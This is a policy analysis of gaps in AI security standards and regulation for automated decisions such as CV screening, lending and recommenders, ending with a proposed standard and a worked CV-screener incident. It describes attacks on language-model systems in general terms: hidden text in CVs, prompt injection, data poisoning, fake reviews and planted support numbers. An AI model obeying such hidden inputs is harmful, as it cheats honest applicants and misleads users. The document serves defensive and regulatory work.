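A good test result also goes out of date. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The advice to monitor and update continuously is consistent with the experiments on language-model defences, in which a stronger attacker broke models that had looked perfectly safe.

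### Who would check the evidence?

No authority checks compliance with EN 304 223. For guidance on assessing whether a system conforms, ETSI refers to a companion document, TS 104 216. In January 2026, techUK described that document as still in development. The AI Standards Hub expects organisations to cite the standard in procurement and supplier requirements, and to use it to produce evidence for audits. The customer would then usually check compliance. A large employer can refuse to buy a screener without an independent test report, but a small one has little bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

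The ETSI standard barely covers job applicants. It requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users. Since prompt injection has no complete fix, the screener's supplier would have to warn the employer, which would have to warn its recruiters. Applicants don't use the screener, so they are not end-users. The standard also has a category called "affected entities", but defines it as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or the decisions based on them. A rejected applicant is directly affected and so, on a literal reading, belongs to neither group. This is probably a drafting mistake. Even if ETSI corrected it, applicants would gain only a recommendation that companies support them during and after a security incident.

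It is also unclear who is responsible after an attack. ETSI requires companies to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but a policy can exclude manipulated answers, as Google's reward programme did when researchers reported fake support numbers. More than 400 people discussed such problems at a NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists how to collect evidence and how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST still has to update its general guidelines on responding to security incidents.

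### Model-risk rules for banks

Banks, unlike most employers, have supervisors who inspect them regularly. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. Banks were to keep a list of their models, have people independent of the developers challenge them, and compare predictions with results. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that leaves out generative and agentic AI. The new guidance therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that reads a borrower's documents, although the bank must still manage that model's risk. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own model-risk principles since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate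 their capital.

These rules are mainly about honest error. Comparing predictions with results can reveal manipulation, but only if it is common. Suppose a bank approves 1,000 loans and expects 5% of borrowers to default. If 20 of them hid debts and really have a 25% chance of defaulting, the expected number of defaults is

980 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.25 = 54

instead of 50. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 7 in either direction, so nobody would notice. If 200 borrowers had hidden debts, the expected number would be 90, and the bank would start asking questions, though only after losing the money.

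NIST warns that optimising a model to resist attack can reduce its accuracy and fairness, so a supervisor who asked for a more robust model could get a less accurate and less fair one. A lender must also obey discrimination law, so it would have to measure robustness, accuracy and fairness together. NIST's draft cybersecurity profile may eventually help banks with this, but it is voluntary, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*.

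US law helps more when someone has tampered with a borrower's own record. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau must normally investigate a disputed entry within 30 days. It has four business days after receiving the required proof to block information that resulted from identity theft. If a thief applies for a credit card in a borrower's name, the borrower can therefore get the false application removed.

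### Medical devices

Medical devices often have to pass a check before they can be sold. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the software's components. In a January 2025 draft on devices that use AI, the FDA named data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to specify IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access.

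Protection against unauthorised access would not stop a clinic from exploiting a flaw in its own skin-cancer detector, such as sensitivity to rulers in the picture. The FDA's draft is more useful here because a manufacturer that tested for evasion might find the flaw.

These rules apply only if the maker intends the product for a medical purpose, so they usually don't cover a general chatbot that answers a patient's question about a medicine, even though hidden instructions made chatbots recommend dangerous drugs in simulated consultations. Recommending a medical device, such as a blood-pressure monitor, does not make an assistant a medical device.

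### Bans on fake reviews

Consumer law comes closest to prohibiting a fake-profile attack. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews generated by AI. A star rating without text counts as a review.

Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. The attack on the Yelp dataset used about 1,218 fake ratings (58 accounts with 21 each). If a court treated each rating as a violation, the maximum penalty would exceed $60 million, although a court would be unlikely to impose that much on a small seller. The bigger problem is finding out who controls the accounts.

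In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025, and it requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. EU consumer law has banned fake reviews since May 2022. It also forbids traders to present reviews as coming from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check. The US rule generally does not hold a site responsible for reviews that it merely hosts.

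A fake review is illegal under these laws whether a shopper or an AI assistant reads it. But attackers can also influence a recommender with fake visits to product pages or instructions hidden in product descriptions. These are not reviews, so regulators would have to rely on general laws against deception.

The US rule also bans a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent if the site covers a category that includes the company's own products. This could apply to a seller who praises a product on several apparently unrelated sites, even if all the praise is accurate.

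### China's measures on AI answers

China's internet regulator made AI data poisoning an enforcement priority after the March 2026 exposé, and several laws already apply to the vendors. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, whose revised version took effect in October 2025, bans false advertising claims and bans businesses from helping others make them through fake transactions or reviews. A vendor that invents customer testimonials for a client can therefore be liable along with the client. Fines for false promotion can reach CNY2 million (about $290,000). One vendor charged CNY3,600 a quarter, so the maximum fine equals about 556 of its quarterly fees. A fine that large could put a small vendor out of business but might not worry a large one.

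China's internet advertising rules, in force since May 2023, require advertisements to be recognisable as such. This matters for planted articles that make no false claims but hide that a seller paid for them. But a label on the original article would not be enough if the assistant left the label out of its answer.

Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, ban platforms from using algorithms to create fake accounts or manipulate search rankings. They mainly restrict the platforms themselves, rather than outsiders such as the sellers and vendors who plant articles.

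### US laws and bills on frontier AI

State laws on frontier AI, the most capable general models, rarely apply to everyday decisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A manipulated CV or loan application falls far below that threshold. The main proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026, also focus on advanced models and their developers.

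Employers could still benefit, because a developer that makes its model more resistant to prompt injection also improves any CV screener built on it. But SB 53 does not require the developer to test how the model scores CVs, and it gives rejected applicants no right to find out whether anyone has tested this.

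## What is missing, and what would a security standard for automated decisions have to cover?

AI now has security standards, and a company that wants to protect a CV screener can consult dozens of documents. But the published baselines set no minimum level of resistance for a screener, and they offer nothing to an applicant who is pushed down the ranking by someone else's hidden text.

### Two attempts to measure the gaps

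In March 2023, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*. In it, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) compared existing and planned standards with known attacks and the draft AI Act. They thought that general standards for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and quality management (ISO 9001) would deal with many of the risks, because AI is software. But they found little on how to measure robustness, or on how to trace where data and AI components came from and who had changed them. No standard covered the skills and tools of the people who would assess AI systems. ISO/IEC 27001 compliance applies to an organisation, so it does not show that any particular system is secure.

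The review was a desk study, and much of the standards work it covered was unfinished. Another inventory had listed more than 250 documents on AI standards, but Bezombes and colleagues could rarely obtain the drafts and could judge them only by their titles.

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure the security gaps in three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read them line by line and recorded a concern wherever following the text as written could weaken security. They scored each concern by multiplying its likelihood, rated from 1 to 5, by its severity, rated from 1 to 4. Four industry experts checked a selection of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones.

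The researchers identified 136 concerns, 78 of them about the NIST framework. Of those 78, 32 were about missing instructions and 20 about vague wording, such as an undefined reference to "acceptable limits". They found that the NIST framework leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, ALTAI 75% and the UK toolkit 80%.

Those percentages are misleading. The paper defines them as the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high, so a document with one serious concern and no others would score 100%. They also don't match the paper's own counts, which give 63% for NIST (49 of 78), 61% for ALTAI (17 of 28) and 63% for the UK toolkit (19 of 30), so the three documents score almost the same. A later passage in the paper gives NIST 56%.

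The paper acknowledges that none of the three is a security standard, and fairly criticises companies for using them as if they were. Its list of vague passages is more useful than its scores, but the research ended in May 2024, so it missed the documents that matter most now.

### Which gaps have narrowed

ISO/IEC 27090 was at an early drafting stage when ENISA reviewed it. That standard and ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, have since been published.

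| Gap in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Shared terms for attacks on AI | Narrower, though "data poisoning" still has more than one meaning |
| Advice on attacks specific to AI | Largely closed by ISO/IEC 27090 and EN 304 223 |
| Security of one system, as opposed to the whole organisation | Narrowing, since the EU's draft standard prEN 18282 starts from the individual system |
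| Origin of data and components | Partly closed, since ETSI requires an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts |
| Measures of robustness | Open |
| Skills of assessors | Mostly open, and most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own |

### Does permission to send a CV include permission to manipulate the score?

Article 15(5) of the AI Act protects systems against "unauthorised third parties", but most people who manipulate recommendations and decisions are allowed to use the channel they attack. US law has the same problem. Musser and colleagues point out that much of the main federal anti-hacking law depends on "unauthorized access", which many attacks on AI do not require. They still advise against a new law, because a ban on "AI hacking" would probably catch too many innocent people.

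The European draft does not settle whether a job applicant who hides a skill list in a CV counts as an attacker. CEN-CENELEC refers to "unauthorized third parties" in the introduction but "malicious third parties" in the definition of AI cybersecurity. Its definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on a specific input, which would include the hidden skill list if the applicant counts as an attacker. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads Article 15 more broadly, as covering "users or third parties" who deliberately try to subvert a system's safeguards, which clearly includes the applicant.

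A standard could avoid the argument about permission by testing whether the input would still have its effect if the person responsible for the decision knew what it was and where it came from. A skill listed openly on a CV passes this test, but hidden text, reviews from invented customers, and praise on three websites that secretly share an owner all fail. The borrower who moves $3,000 of debt just before the reporting date also fails, even though they may not have broken any rule.

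That last result would be unfair in a law that punished borrowers, but it is acceptable in a standard for providers, which would only require the lender's supplier to make the score less sensitive to one day's balance. A duty to resist manipulation can therefore cover more cases than a ban on manipulating.

### Recommendations outside the high-risk class

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, which leaves out most shopping assistants and general chatbots that answer health questions. Laws on large platforms, fake reviews and medical devices partly fill this gap, but the provider of a small shop's assistant has no specific duty to measure how often a stranger's web page changes the assistant's answers.

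It would make more sense to base the duty on a recommender's subject and number of users than to put every recommender in the high-risk class, since a bad suggestion for a novel does little harm. For example, an AI search service that answers millions of customer-support questions a year should have to measure how often it gives out a scammer's phone number.

### Nobody has set a pass mark

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues read the second requirement as weaker and leave the choice of thresholds to future work.

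Guides for companies have the same gap. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for makers of recruitment software. Their toolkit includes a question about which threshold the provider applies but does not suggest one. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no question about whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests, so a provider whose screener failed every test could truthfully answer yes. The clause on acceptance criteria in the European draft is less than a page long.

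A standard also could not set one number for all systems. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness test needs a precise goal and a list of the input changes that matter for each use, because "robust to dissimilar inputs" could mean almost anything. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for monitoring standards to specify detection times, false-alarm rates and coverage that an outsider can verify.

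For hiring, a pass mark could start from the harm. Let *m* be the share of CVs that applicants manipulate and *s* the attack success rate, with each success costing one honest applicant a place on the shortlist. If society will accept one such loss per 10,000 applications, then

*m* × *s* ≤ 1/10,000

If 1% of CVs are manipulated, *s* can be at most 1%. If the share rises to 5%, the limit falls to 0.2%, so an unchanged screener could pass this year and fail next year. A committee of security engineers should not decide alone how many lost interviews to accept, because that is a political question.

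### Who tells the people affected?

Under the AI Act, the employer has to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. Neither this notice nor the right to an explanation would reveal that another applicant had cheated.

Article 73 of the Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, a duty that *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) links to adversarial attacks. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A lost job interview would rarely qualify, and even if it did, the provider would have to report it to an authority, not to the applicant.

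CEN-CENELEC's definition of cybersecurity risk makes this worse. A note to the definition describes the risk as harm to "an organization", although the introduction also mentions harm to fundamental rights. An employer that assessed only its own losses could conclude that hidden text hardly matters.

Most participants in the workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report agreed that people should know when an AI model is involved in a high-risk decision about them. Many also wanted developers to disclose important trade-offs, such as accepting weaker security for better performance, partly so that people could seek redress. They disagreed about how much further disclosure should go, and many opposed publishing every vulnerability.

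Warning the people harmed by an attack is easier for recommendations than for hiring, because the person harmed by a bad recommendation is the one who asked for it. A chatbot company that learns of a fake support number can search its logs for every conversation that contained it and warn those users. After an attack on a hiring system, somebody first has to work out which applicants lost a place.

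### Three arguments against another standard

One objection is that ordinary security and quality rules are enough. Bezombes and colleagues point out that data poisoning is a form of data manipulation, which existing standards already address. Musser and colleagues similarly saw no need for a separate process for AI flaws, and wanted to extend the existing systems for numbering vulnerabilities and rating their severity.

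This is right about passwords, version control and logs, but less convincing for attackers who never break in. *From Models to Services* (2026) finds that the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, address nearly all of its security goals only at the management level. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a set of industry interviews, one participant complained that the ISO standard in use ignored threats specific to AI, and that the company could not assure its clients of its suppliers' security. That is one person's opinion, but small buyers of CV screeners are in the same position.

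The objection does show that any new standard should be short. Software with an AI component may already have to satisfy prEN 18282 and the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, with ISO/IEC 27090 as extra guidance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for research to map which threats each covers, where they overlap and which threats none of them covers.

A more serious objection is that standards are premature while defences are so weak, but this only counts against standards that prescribe particular defences. Bezombes and colleagues warned that parts of the field were too immature to standardise. A standard that had made spotlighting compulsory in 2024 would now oblige companies to use a defence that adaptive attackers almost always beat. A standard could instead require adaptive tests that report the number of attempts, which researchers already know how to run. It could also require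 limits on what a model's output can do, which work even if the model is easy to fool. Bezombes and colleagues also complained that published results are often impossible to compare, and a standard for reporting tests would help to fix that.

Musser and colleagues wanted governments to provide test beds or audits as well as writing standards. They saw an example to follow in the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary US programme that developers can use to check their systems for bias. They suggested choosing a few high-risk uses and building audit tools for those.

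This is the most persuasive of the three. A public test facility could use a stronger attacker than a small supplier can afford, try the same attacks on every product and keep some of them secret so that nobody trains against them. Google DeepMind's tests showed that the choice of attacker matters a great deal. But the facility would still need rules on what counts as a success and how many attempts the attacker gets, so a few pages of rules and a facility together would do more good than either alone.

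### What the standard would contain

No standards body has proposed the list below. It is a synthesis of the attacks, test results and legal gaps described so far.

| Part | What it would require |
| --- | --- |
| Threat model | For each use, state who gains from a false result, what they can change and how often they can try |
| Data and sources | Record where everything that can affect the output came from, and keep outsiders' text apart from instructions as far as the design allows |
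| Testing | Use attackers who know the defences, and report their tools, their number of attempts and the success rate of their best attack |
| Limits on automatic effect | Cap what unverified material can change before a person approves it |
| Logs | Keep enough to show what the system received and how it reached the result |
| Incident reporting | Tell customers and the authority within a fixed time, even if nobody broke into anything |
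| Rollback | Keep an earlier version ready, and test it against new attacks too |
| Redress | Find the people who lost out, tell them without waiting for a request, and reconsider their cases |

The details of such a standard would differ between uses. A lender's threat model would include borrowers who time their debts and thieves who apply in other people's names. The provider of a shopping assistant cannot tightly limit the influence of outside text, so it would have to rely more on counting independent publishers and checking that products exist.

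### The standard applied to a CV screener

All the figures in this example are invented, except the 1% rate of hidden text. A supplier's screener handles 100,000 applications a year for 250 vacancies, or 400 per vacancy, and recruiters read the top 30 for each vacancy. About 1,000 of the CVs contain hidden text, or about four per vacancy.

**Threat model.** Punzi and colleagues divide screening with hiring software into five stages: the software extracts the text, converts it into numbers, scores each candidate and produces a shortlist, and then a person decides. The applicant controls the whole PDF and so can attack from the first stage on. Each applicant gets one try per vacancy, but the supplier should assume that someone with a trial account has practised 1,000 times and posted the best trick online. This threat model excludes visible false claims, because recruiters can question them.

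The screener reads each page as an image and flags any difference between the visible text and the text stored in the file. It takes the job description only from the employer's system, and a notice inside a CV cannot change it.

The supplier does not own the language model but remains responsible for the finished product. According to Punzi and colleagues, the model's maker has to give the supplier only fairly general information, while the detailed technical documentation goes to the authorities on request. Under the Act, the two companies are expected to close this information gap with a written agreement, which should fix the model version, require notice of any change and allow adversarial testing.

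For the test, people who know how the screener works get 1,000 attempts to develop their tricks. They then apply the best one to fresh CVs that the screener had ranked below 100th, which chance alone would almost never lift into the top 30. To show with 95% confidence that the trick works less than 1% of the time, they need 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with only one. Borderline candidates need less help to reach the top 30, so the testers also measure how many points the trick adds.

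If 1% of the 1,000 manipulated CVs succeeded, 10 honest applicants would lose an interview each year, compared with 400 if 40% succeeded.

Suppose the comparison catches 900 of the 1,000 manipulated CVs and wrongly flags 297 (0.3%) of the other 99,000. Recruiters would have about 1,200 flagged CVs to review each year, or roughly five per vacancy, which is few enough that the employer has no excuse for rejecting them automatically.

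**Limits.** Free text can add at most 5 of the 100 points. Recruiters also read 20 random CVs from outside the top 30.

**Logs.** For each application, the supplier keeps the original PDF, the page images, the extracted text, the job description, the model version and its instructions, the score and rank, and what the recruiter did. At 2 megabytes each, a year's applications take up 200 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Privacy is harder, because data-protection law does not let employers keep rejected applicants' CVs indefinitely. Six months might be a reasonable compromise. The log must include the model's output, because the model's maker may retire that version before anyone investigates.

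On 1 February, the model's maker updates it without warning, in breach of the agreement. A new trick, which adds visible but meaningless-looking text to a CV, starts to work, and applicants share it. On 10 March, a recruiter reports a high score that nothing in the CV supports. The supplier searches the logs and finds the trick in 60 CVs across 15 vacancies.

The supplier warns all its customers and the authority within three days, and returns to the earlier model version after testing it against the trick. Because the software scores each CV separately and the log holds every score, the supplier has to rescore only the 60 altered CVs, with the added text removed. It finds that the trick put 22 of them on a shortlist, so 22 other applicants missed one. The trick therefore worked for 37% of the altered CVs, compared with 1% in the test the product had passed.

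Fourteen of the 22 had applied for jobs that are still open. The employers tell them what happened, without naming the people who cheated, and recruiters read their CVs. The other eight had applied for jobs that someone else has since taken. The employers owe them the same explanation and can offer to consider them for the next vacancy. It is hard to say whether they also deserve compensation, because a place on the shortlist offered only a chance of an interview, and nobody knows which of them would have got the job.
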